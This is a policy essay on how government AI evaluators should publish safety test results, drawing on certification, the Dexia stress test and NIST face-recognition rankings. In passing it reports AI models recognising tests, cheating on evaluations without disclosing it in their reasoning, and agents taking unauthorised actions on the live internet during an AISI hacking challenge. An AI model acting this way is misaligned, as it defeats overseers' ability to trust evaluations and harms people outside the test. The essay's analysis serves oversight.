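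Narayan's January answer suggests that the UK government would resist such a register. But in July he named three companies that were giving AISI their models before release, so the sensitivities don't always prevent disclosure. xAI and Meta, which the January question had also mentioned, were not among the three. Without a register, the public can't tell whether they refused, AISI didn't ask, or they had an arrangement that the minister chose not to mention.

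## Why a published score is not a safety certificate

A developer whose model does well in a government test has good reason to advertise the result. Customers may mistake the result for official approval, although AISI and CAISI test models but don't approve them. A safety certificate is a formal statement that a product meets a defined standard and that people may rely on the product for a stated use.

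### What a certificate adds to a test

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains how certification works. Someone writes a standard listing the requirements a product must meet, and a laboratory tests the product. An organisation independent of both the manufacturer and the user then reviews the evidence and, if satisfied, states that the product meets the requirements. A test can supply evidence for this statement, but it doesn't certify the product.

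A certificate also has a limited scope. In one of Carnahan and Phelps's examples, a standard that covers only the cord of an electric coffee pot can't establish that the pot is safe, because the heating element might be faulty.

The table compares a certificate with CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

| | Safety certificate | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Requirements the product must meet | A list of tests, with no requirements |
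| Scope | The product and the uses covered | The model and settings tested, with no approved use |
| Threshold | A line between pass and fail | None, so a score of 39.3 on hacking puzzles is neither |
| Who stands behind it | A certifier vouches that the product meets the standard | CAISI vouches for its measurements only |

Even a real certificate guarantees less than many buyers assume. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the international standard's definition, which says that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

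Governments can't yet certify AI models as safe, because they haven't agreed on what a safe model must do. The international network of government evaluators published its views on testing in February 2026, and NIST described the consensus as preliminary. It covered how to run tests, which is easier to agree on than how well a model must do on them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government oversee the accreditation of private AI auditors and have a neutral body assign them to developers. Accreditation means checking that the auditors are competent. The memo says AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by developers or by evaluators the developers choose. Most of the evidence does come from developers, but the memo overlooks AISI and CAISI. Accreditation would make test results more trustworthy,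 but it wouldn't supply the missing threshold because it sets standards for auditors, not for models.

### From "no problem found" to "safe for my use"

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarise patients' records and emails. A manager reads that none of the hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, and reasons as follows:

1. CAISI found no attack that works.
2. Therefore no attack works.
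3. Therefore the model is safe for our hospital.

CAISI's evidence supports only the first statement. Its testers used publicly known attacks, so a new one might succeed. Even a model that nobody could hijack might leave a patient's allergy out of a summary.

A test can miss a problem because the evaluator didn't try hard enough. UK AISI found in March 2026 that models solve more hacking tasks with a larger token budget, so a failure on a small budget doesn't prove that a task is beyond the model. AISI also warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results, and says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR.

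A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Similarly, US regulators revealed in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Nobody has to program a language model to do this, since it may notice clues such as an artificial task. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

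Reading a model's written reasoning won't reliably rule out that it recognised the test. In AISI's July 2026 tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

The model can change after the test. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as GLM-5.2. A security team that relied on the assessment of the older model would therefore underestimate the newer one. A hospital that buys its AI through a software supplier may not know when the supplier switches versions.

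Finally, the customer may use the model in a setting that nobody tested. An AISI test in which AI agents acted against real people shows how much the setting matters. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's account. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

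UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. If it had run the challenge on a closed network, Mythos 5 could not have reached anyone outside and would have looked better behaved.

A bad result can also mislead readers about untested settings. AISI points out that customers can't buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The incident is a strong warning to anyone who plans to give an agent wide internet access and few safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence about the risks of a chatbot that answers questions on a company's website.

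### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose an evaluator puts a model through 300 independent trials and it never fails. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^300.

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. In a million similar uses, a model with a 1 percent failure rate would fail about 10,000 times.

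If a model completes a series of trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on its failure rate. After 300 trials, that limit is 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show this. To show that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure.

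The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model always responds to a given question the same way, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is almost 10 percent.

Small tests can easily miss fairly common problems. In AISI's hacking challenge, agents took unauthorised action in about 8 percent of runs. If every run had carried that risk, a ten-run test would have missed this behaviour more than 40 percent of the time.

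Even a very large test supports conclusions only about uses similar to those it covered. Attackers look for a request that works and then repeat it, so a model that fails once in 10,000 ordinary requests may fail almost every time for an attacker who has found the right wording.

### Dexia: a pass in July, a rescue in October

A test with an official threshold can also create false confidence, as it did with the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia in 2011. That year's European stress test required banks to keep high-quality capital of at least 5 percent of risk-adjusted assets in a hypothetical downturn. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011), Dexia's ratio would fall from 12.1 percent to 10.4 percent, more than double the minimum.

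Dexia used its stress test result to reassure investors. *Dexia Shares Fall Off A Cliff* (shockedinvestor, 2011) quotes the bank's statement that its "strong capital base" would let it withstand the test's assumptions, which it called very conservative. *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (Better Markets, 2011) quotes a Financial Times report that Dexia had emerged from the test as "one of the safest banks in Europe".

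The test measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses. It included higher borrowing costs, but Finextra's *Stressful times for Eurozone* (2011) noted that it had no component for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs out of cash. A family with a €500,000 house and a €300,000 loan owns more than it owes, but it will still default if the whole loan falls due tomorrow and it can't borrow elsewhere.

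The bank Dexia was in a similar position. *Belgium and France*, a case study of its rescues, reports that Dexia needed €96 billion of short-term financing in September 2011. It also held €22 billion of government debt at the end of 2010, when investors were losing confidence in several European governments. The stress test assumed that none of those governments would default.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012* (2014) describes what went wrong:

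- Interest rates fell sharply over the summer, and Dexia had to hand over billions of euros in extra collateral on contracts it used to manage interest-rate risk.
- Many of its bonds came due when it was hard to sell new ones.
- The assets it pledged to obtain loans lost value.
- It announced a loss of almost €4 billion for the second quarter, and many investors lost confidence.
- On 3 October the rating agency Moody's downgraded Dexia's Belgian subsidiary, and customers withdrew several hundred million euros within about a week.

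Belgium bought the subsidiary for €4 billion on 20 October. Belgium, France and Luxembourg also agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's funding, according to the Mail & Guardian.

Officials disagreed about whether the test was to blame. Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission argued economic conditions had worsened since July. But City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that Andrea Enria, then chair of the European Banking Authority, admitted the tests had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how they treated government debt.

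Dexia's chief executive, Pierre Mariani, insisted that the bank had only ever had a liquidity problem. If he was right, the test result was correct on the narrow question it covered. But he had an interest in saying this, and his claim is hard to accept fully given the second-quarter loss and the further €5.5 billion of capital that Belgium and France had to put into the group at the end of 2012.

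The regulators had warned readers about these limits. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) called meeting the 5 percent minimum "necessary but not sufficient". It also warned that a worsening debt crisis could make funding scarcer as well as more expensive, which is much of what happened to Dexia. Despite these warnings, Dexia presented its pass as proof of strength.

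### How companies advertise NIST's face recognition results

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 and publishes results for each company by name. This record shows what developers may do with favourable AI evaluations.

In its first report, NIST told readers to ignore any experiments unrelated to their problem. It recommended using the results as one of several sources of information.

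To take part, companies must accept NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021). The agreement bars anonymous participation and requires companies that use their results to state that they are not an endorsement by NIST. It also allows companies to submit software they don't sell, so a customer who buys a product from a highly ranked company may get different software from what NIST tested.

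Companies use their rankings in marketing. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest results reinforced its "leadership in trusted biometrics". The company said it came first in most of the tested scenarios, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). ROC, an American company, describes its algorithms as "NIST-ranked". Even an algorithm that came last could be described this way, although the term sounds like a mark of quality.

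Companies can also cite a good score in answer to criticism that the test didn't address. Critics have accused Clearview AI and other high-scoring companies of inaccuracy, abuse and threats to individual liberty. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, called a high NIST score an "unmistakable validation". The score is good evidence about accuracy, but it has no bearing on whether the police should use the product or will misuse it.

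Even on accuracy, the rankings can hide differences that matter to the people in the photographs. In 2019, NIST tested algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images and found more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. NIST found that the gaps were much larger for false matches than for missed matches, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. But some algorithms didn't show this problem, and NIST expected the most accurate ones to have smaller differences.

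An average can hide such a gap. Suppose an algorithm makes 900,000 comparisons for one group, with one false match in 10,000, and 100,000 for another group, with one in 1,000. It makes 90 false matches in the larger group and 100 in the smaller one. The overall rate is about two in 10,000, but a false match is ten times as likely in the smaller group as in the larger one.

The harm an error does also depends on its type and on how the software is used. A missed match may force someone to type a password, whereas a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. A buyer therefore needs to know which errors the software makes and for whom. NIST's detailed testing revealed those differences, so misleading rankings are a reason to publish more detail rather than to test less.

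### Scope statements, expiry dates and disclaimers

An evaluator can make false assurance less likely by stating next to the score what was and wasn't tested. For GLM-5.2, the statement might read: "We tried publicly known hijacking attacks on the downloaded model. We did not test new attacks or Z.ai's online service." This would help the hospital manager more than a general warning that no test is perfect. But as Dexia showed, a company can repeat the result and leave out the limits. Evaluators could reduce this risk by putting the result and its limits in the same sentence, and by publicly correcting developers that quote them misleadingly.

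Results should also have an expiry date. ISO (2020), the international standards body, added "expiry" to its defined terms for certification and testing. A July score remains a record of how the model performed in July, but customers should stop relying on it when the developer changes the model. They should also stop after a fixed period even if the model stays the same, because attackers find new jailbreaks.

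An expiry date is more useful if someone repeats the test. NIST lets companies submit new face recognition software as often as every four months. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the US Federal Communications Commission goes further for radio transmitters, requiring the organisations that certify them to obtain samples from suppliers or shops and check that they still conform. An AI evaluator could similarly test the version that ordinary customers receive, at least with its safeguards on.

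A single overall score can hide a weakness in one area behind a strength in another. For example, a model that resists hijacking but readily answers dangerous biology questions could get a reassuring average. Publishing separate scores avoids this, but it gives more companies a result to advertise. ROC's press release presents the company as the top American provider, while IDEMIA can claim first place in most scenarios. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which results matter for each common use and present those together.

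Disclaimers are the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. US law requires dietary supplements that make certain health claims to carry a disclaimer that the government hasn't evaluated those claims. In 2015 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed research on this disclaimer and concluded that it doesn't reliably communicate what it is meant to. Companies that buy AI models probably read more carefully than shoppers, so a disclaimer could affect them differently.

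Cognitec's *Independent Vendor Tests* page shows that a disclaimer does little to restrict marketing. Cognitec states there that the results are not a government endorsement, but also uses them to call its software "one of the least biased" face recognition technologies and argues that they "can be generalized to similar unknown sets of data". The claim about bias is based on NIST's measurements and may be correct. But a customer who believes the disclaimer can still assume, without checking, that their own photographs resemble NIST's.

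That disclaimer addresses whether NIST endorses a product, but most buyers may care more about whether the product will work for them. AISI or CAISI could cheaply test whether a more specific warning helps. They could show some buyers a result with the warning and others the same result without it, then ask both groups which uses they think the model is safe for.

### False assurance when results stay secret

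Keeping a score secret stops people from misreading it, but they often still know that a test took place, and that alone can falsely reassure them. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it told customers in its announcement that the UK institute had tested the model before release, but not what the institute had found.

A model released after government testing hasn't necessarily passed, although a customer who knows only that it was tested and released may think so. AISI has no power to block a release, and it found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested for its 2025 trends report.

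If the government keeps its results secret, the developer has no score to advertise, and fewer people may notice a brief mention of testing than a high ranking. But if customers mistake testing for government approval, the mistake is harder to correct because they have no published findings to check. To prevent it by secrecy alone, the government would have to hide the testing itself and stop the developer from mentioning it. If the government can't or won't do that, it should at least publish what it tested and say that it did not decide to release the model.

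## Choosing what to publish, when and under whose authority

An evaluator that decides to publish a result must also choose its form, timing and readers. In 2010 Tarullo considered only whether to publish bank stress test results individually, together or not at all. AI evaluators have more to decide because some details could help an attacker.

### Six choices and their costs

Each choice in the table eases one of the concerns from earlier sections and worsens another.

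| Choice | What it eases | What it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the model instead of giving an aggregate | Accountability: readers know which developer must answer | Developers may avoid tests, and attackers learn which model to use |
| Giving a score instead of a range or a written finding | Credibility: others can compare it with their own tests | Readers may rank models on differences due to chance |
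| Publishing at once instead of waiting | Defenders get an early warning | Attackers may learn of a flaw before the developer repairs it |
| Releasing everything instead of redacting or limiting access | Credibility: outsiders can check the methods | Information hazard |
| Including the developer's reply | Mistakes and unfair comparisons | Delay, and pressure to soften the wording |
| Publishing automatically instead of case by case | Selective disclosure | Officials can't easily hold back an unexpectedly dangerous result |

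Ranges don't always solve the problem of noisy scores. If an evaluator reports hacking scores in 20-point bands, GLM-5.2's 39.3 falls in the 20–40 band and a model with 40.7 falls in the next one, although chance could easily explain the difference. A much weaker model with 21 would share GLM-5.2's band. The evaluator would do better to report each score with its margin of error and add a written finding that explains the conditions, such as "small, weakly defended networks".

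Tiered access means giving different readers different versions. The developer might get a working jailbreak, security agencies the full results, hospitals and banks a warning they can act on, and the public a summary. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 20 recipients and 63 percent with 200. Companies with more access also learn which models to avoid before their competitors do.

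How much these drawbacks matter depends on the backstop, which was public capital for banks in 2009 and can be a repair, a delayed release or a legal power to restrict the model in the case of AI.

### An open-weight model with weak safeguards

Suppose an evaluator downloads a newly released open-weight model and finds that common jailbreaks defeat its safeguards. The evaluator should publish the model's name, its score and a written finding within days, but leave out any new jailbreak and the text of the model's dangerous answers. The developer should get a day or two to point out errors, but the evaluator has no reason to wait for a repair, which can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

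A power to restrict the model doesn't help much either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally cover modified versions too, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had downloaded the model could keep running it independently. The United States would also struggle to enforce an order against a company in China.

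There is less reason for secrecy here than in banking, where regulators hesitate to reveal bad news that they can't contain. An attacker can discover the model's weakness by trying a few known jailbreaks, so secrecy would protect little and would mainly keep the information from businesses choosing a model and people who defend networks. If the result is published, these groups can protect themselves, and cloud companies can refuse to host the model.

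This conclusion would change if the evaluator had confirmed that the model gives accurate instructions for making a biological weapon. The evaluator should then tell security agencies and the companies that sell the necessary materials, and publish only the general finding about safeguards, because official confirmation that the instructions are accurate would help novices.

Timing also matters, because a developer that hasn't yet released the weights can still postpone the release and strengthen the safeguards. The four days between the Kimi K3 assessment and the planned release of the weights were probably too few for retraining. Under the July FRONTIER text, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report. But the developer could publish that report on the day of the release, too late to prevent downloads.

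### An unreleased model with strong hacking ability

Secrecy is more useful before a model's release, because rival states and other outsiders can't yet test the model themselves. The evaluator should give the result to the developer and the responsible agencies, then publish the score, with the model's name, when the model is released to the public.

If defenders need to prepare earlier, the evaluator can warn them that at least one unreleased model has the ability, without naming the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so readers could still guess the developer from a short list.

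The fallback is to delay the release or limit it to trusted customers. The US executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days for government testing. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. It is unclear what would happen if the testers didn't finish in time or still disagreed with the developer about a fix. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of retaliation.

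Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, Transformer reports. Conner reports that access returned on 1 July.

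These models had already been released, but the episode is a useful guide to restricting any powerful model. Customers lost access without seeing a test result that justified the decision. Once the government had acted, everyone knew that officials were worried about those two models, so hiding the existence of a problem protected very little. A government that restricts a model should immediately name it, describe the kind of danger and state what the developer must do to lift the restriction, though it can still withhold the technique.

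The July FRONTIER text would require the Commerce Secretary to publish final emergency orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones. A provisional order would go to congressional committees within three days and can last up to 45 days, so the public could wait more than six weeks for an official explanation.

If the government has no power to delay a model's release and the developer insists on going ahead, the evaluator should warn the public perhaps two weeks before the release, because the ability will soon be available anyway and defenders can use the time. The evaluator should also publish sooner if a comparable model is already on sale. If someone steals the weights, the evaluator should treat the model as open-weight, because its developer no longer controls every copy.

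Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This would be a last resort for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It could work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for downloaded copies.

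### A flaw the developer can repair in weeks

Suppose attackers can hijack a released, closed model by hiding instructions in calendar invitations, and the developer needs about 30 days to fix the flaw. The evaluator should tell the developer at once, wait for the repair and test it. It should then publish the finding with the model's name, the dates of the warning and the repair, and the developer's reply. If the flaw is still there after 45 days, the evaluator should publish anyway but leave out the working attack.

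The argument for waiting depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw themselves. If they have a 2 percent chance of finding it each day, the chance that they find it within 30 days is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45.

Waiting therefore gives the developer a 55 percent chance of finishing the repair first. But after 90 days, the chance that attackers have found the flaw is about 84 percent. A developer that asks for three months would expose its customers to a large risk they don't know about. The real daily chance of discovery is usually unknown, but a deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry in any case.

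Customers may also be able to protect themselves before the repair. A hospital, for example, could disconnect its AI assistant from staff calendars. But a public warning about calendars would show attackers where to look, so it is worthwhile only if many customers would act on it. The evaluator could instead ask the developer to switch off the calendar feature for everyone, which would protect even customers who never read warnings.

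The repair is the main protection for customers here, and switching off the feature is a temporary one. If the developer refuses both, only publication can still protect them, so the evaluator should publish without waiting for the deadline and explain how to avoid the feature.

The evaluator should publish early if criminals are already using the flaw, because secrecy then protects only the developer's reputation. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, publishing when the first company finishes its repair would expose the others' customers, so the evaluator should set one deadline for all of them and not extend it for the slowest.

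### A model with no alarming results

The evaluator should publish reassuring results as well as bad ones. Otherwise the public record will consist mostly of failures, and readers won't know whether a model without a report did well or was never tested. A reassuring report should have the same form as a bad one. It should name the exact model version, list the tests, give an upper limit on the failure rate and set an expiry date.

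The main risk of publishing a favorable result is false assurance, since the developer will probably advertise it. The model needs no immediate repair, so the safeguard is the evaluator's ability to correct the record. The evaluator should retest the model after major updates and publicly withdraw a result that no longer holds.

The July FRONTIER text would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. An auditor that decides its earlier reassuring finding is no longer valid would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and the developer. But the duty to publish would cover only the auditors' regular reports, which are due at least every six months. A hospital could therefore rely for months on a finding that the auditor had already withdrawn. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to announce the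 withdrawal immediately, even if the reasons had to stay secret for a while.

If the evaluator had only three days with the model, or couldn't test a version with the safeguards off, it should report insufficient evidence instead of a good result. An evaluator that lacks the resources to retest should give its results an early expiry date, perhaps three months after the test.

### Timing can reveal a secret result

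Following the recommendations for repairable flaws and reassuring results can reveal which models have flaws if the evaluator publishes the reassuring results sooner. Suppose it tests ten closed models and a week later publishes reports on the eight without serious flaws. Attackers can infer that the other two have serious flaws weeks before the developers finish repairing them.

The evaluator can avoid this by basing the delay on facts everyone knows before the test. It might publish every report on a released closed model 45 days after testing ends, on an open-weight model within a week, and on an unreleased model when the model is released. Attacks already under way would justify an exception.

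A fixed publication schedule delays some reassuring reports, and a developer may have updated its model by the time they appear. But it prevents officials from choosing a convenient moment to release bad news.

### What current laws require

Existing laws mostly require developers, rather than governments, to publish information about AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, which explain how the developers identify and manage serious risks. A framework sets out a developer's plans, so readers also need test results to find out whether the plans worked.

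The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office strong powers to obtain information but no clear duty to share it. Article 92 allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Article 78 requires officials and those experts to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, especially to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security. The Commission could still publish a conclusion such as "the safeguards failed", as long as it protects the confidential details.

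Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. A company could argue that publication isn't necessary and that it therefore needn't publish anything.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security information. The state's annual reports will cover serious incidents, but only in anonymous, aggregate form. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out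 the law to affect AI governance around the world.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report serious incidents. Neither state runs a testing body like AISI, so neither law settles when a government should publish its own findings.

The UK has no equivalent statute. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but in July 2026 its AI minister was still defending the voluntary system. AISI therefore publishes results at its own and ministers' discretion.

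### What the American bills would change

The July FRONTIER text would require any developer of a frontier model, which the bill defines by the computing power used in training, to publish a report before or at release. The report would include the results of the developer's own catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers could postpone it for confidential releases made for security reasons.

The requirement to hire an independent auditor would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This probably excludes Z.ai and Moonshot AI, whose models CAISI has tested. For the companies it does cover, the bill sets out a timetable:

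| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The auditor sends its report to the government and the developer simultaneously |
| Within 14 days | The developer tells the auditor how it will fix any problems |
| Within another 7 days | The auditor gives its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate |
| Within 30 days of the start | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |

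Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the government sees them. But the developer wouldn't have to publish its repair plan or the auditor's opinion of it, so readers might learn about a weakness but not whether the proposed fix was any good.

The developer would make the redactions and explain why they were necessary. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and a senior Commerce Department official would have 30 days to rule on it. Customers and journalists could not challenge redactions, and they could not get the government's copy through the Freedom of Information Act because the bill exempts it.

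*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on disclosing catastrophic-risk tests.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Customers would then know that any such model on sale had been approved, and might mistake this for a guarantee of safety. A licensing law that doesn't also require the government to publish the reasons for its decisions could create more false assurance than today's system of testing without approval.

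The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise greater transparency from developers but don't mention publishing what the evaluators find. That omission matters more than it would in the other two bills, which rely on private auditors. The government would hold the best evidence about American models, and could keep all of it secret if the final law included no duty to publish. Most of the law's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

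Anthropic has proposed its own legislation, which would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, be open with the public about the findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The public would have more information, but would still need an official account to check the developers' accounts against.

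### Private auditors and the proposed clearinghouse

Whoever runs the tests will strongly influence what the public learns. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are so few frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. But it warns that a requirement for CAISI to review models is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases.

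The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors. It proposes an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would accredit and assign them, funded by fees from developers that opt in. Neutral assignment addresses a conflict of interest, because an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has reason to please it. The problem is already pressing because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

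The memo's case for private auditors rests partly on two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which it says have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This is also a problem for a federal clearinghouse, because a president who can pressure an agency that tests models may also be able to pressure the body that accredits and assigns the auditors. Voluntary fees are another weakness, because a developer that expects bad results can refuse to join.

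A clearinghouse would be a good place to publish results, although publication isn't among the memo's four main recommendations. It could publish every auditor's findings in the same format, record which developers had refused to take part, and prevent a company from quietly replacing an auditor that criticised it. If the clearinghouse didn't publish results, it would give developers better auditors but leave the public dependent on what developers chose to reveal.

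### A duty to publish or discretion

Discretion lets officials reassure developers whose cooperation they need and respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw, such as AI models finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. An evaluator with discretion may still publish unwelcome findings, as AISI did in its critical reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Leaving publication to officials' discretion has a weakness, because what gets published then depends on who is in office. In June 2026 the administration reportedly halted CAISI's public reports without changing any law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate bill, would write CAISI's current role into law, which Transformer says could help protect it from political influence. But if the law left publication to officials, a future administration could withhold the centre's reports without closing it.

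A legal duty to publish would make officials justify secrecy instead of making outsiders argue for disclosure, but it would work badly if the exceptions were too broad. The Freedom of Information Act already requires disclosure, with exceptions, and the administration used those exceptions to withhold its AI testing framework.

A better law would limit exceptions to details that would give an attacker significant help, reveal a trade secret or expose a flaw before its repair deadline. Officials would have to redact those details and publish the rest, including the conclusion. Each redaction would expire after a fixed period unless officials renewed it in writing. The evaluator would also keep a public list of its tests. The list would show every unreleased model's hacking results as withheld, alarming or not, to avoid drawing attention to particular models.

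The evaluator should decide what to publish under these rules. Security agencies could object within a fixed period and the developer could comment, but neither should have a veto. A reviewer with access to the full results should settle disputes. In Britain the reviewer could be Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already reads classified material. American courts can also review secret documents, but they are slow. An independent inspector would be more useful there for results that soon go out of date.

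A duty to publish could also lead developers to deny an evaluator access to their models. This is a minor problem in the EU, where developers can't lawfully refuse a valid request, so the EU has the strongest case for adopting the duty now. Britain and the United States should combine the duty with a legal right to test models. Until they have that right, AISI and CAISI could write the publication rules into their agreements with developers before testing begins. If several major developers refused, accepting narrower publication for a while would be better than losing the tests, provided the evaluators published the terms they accepted.
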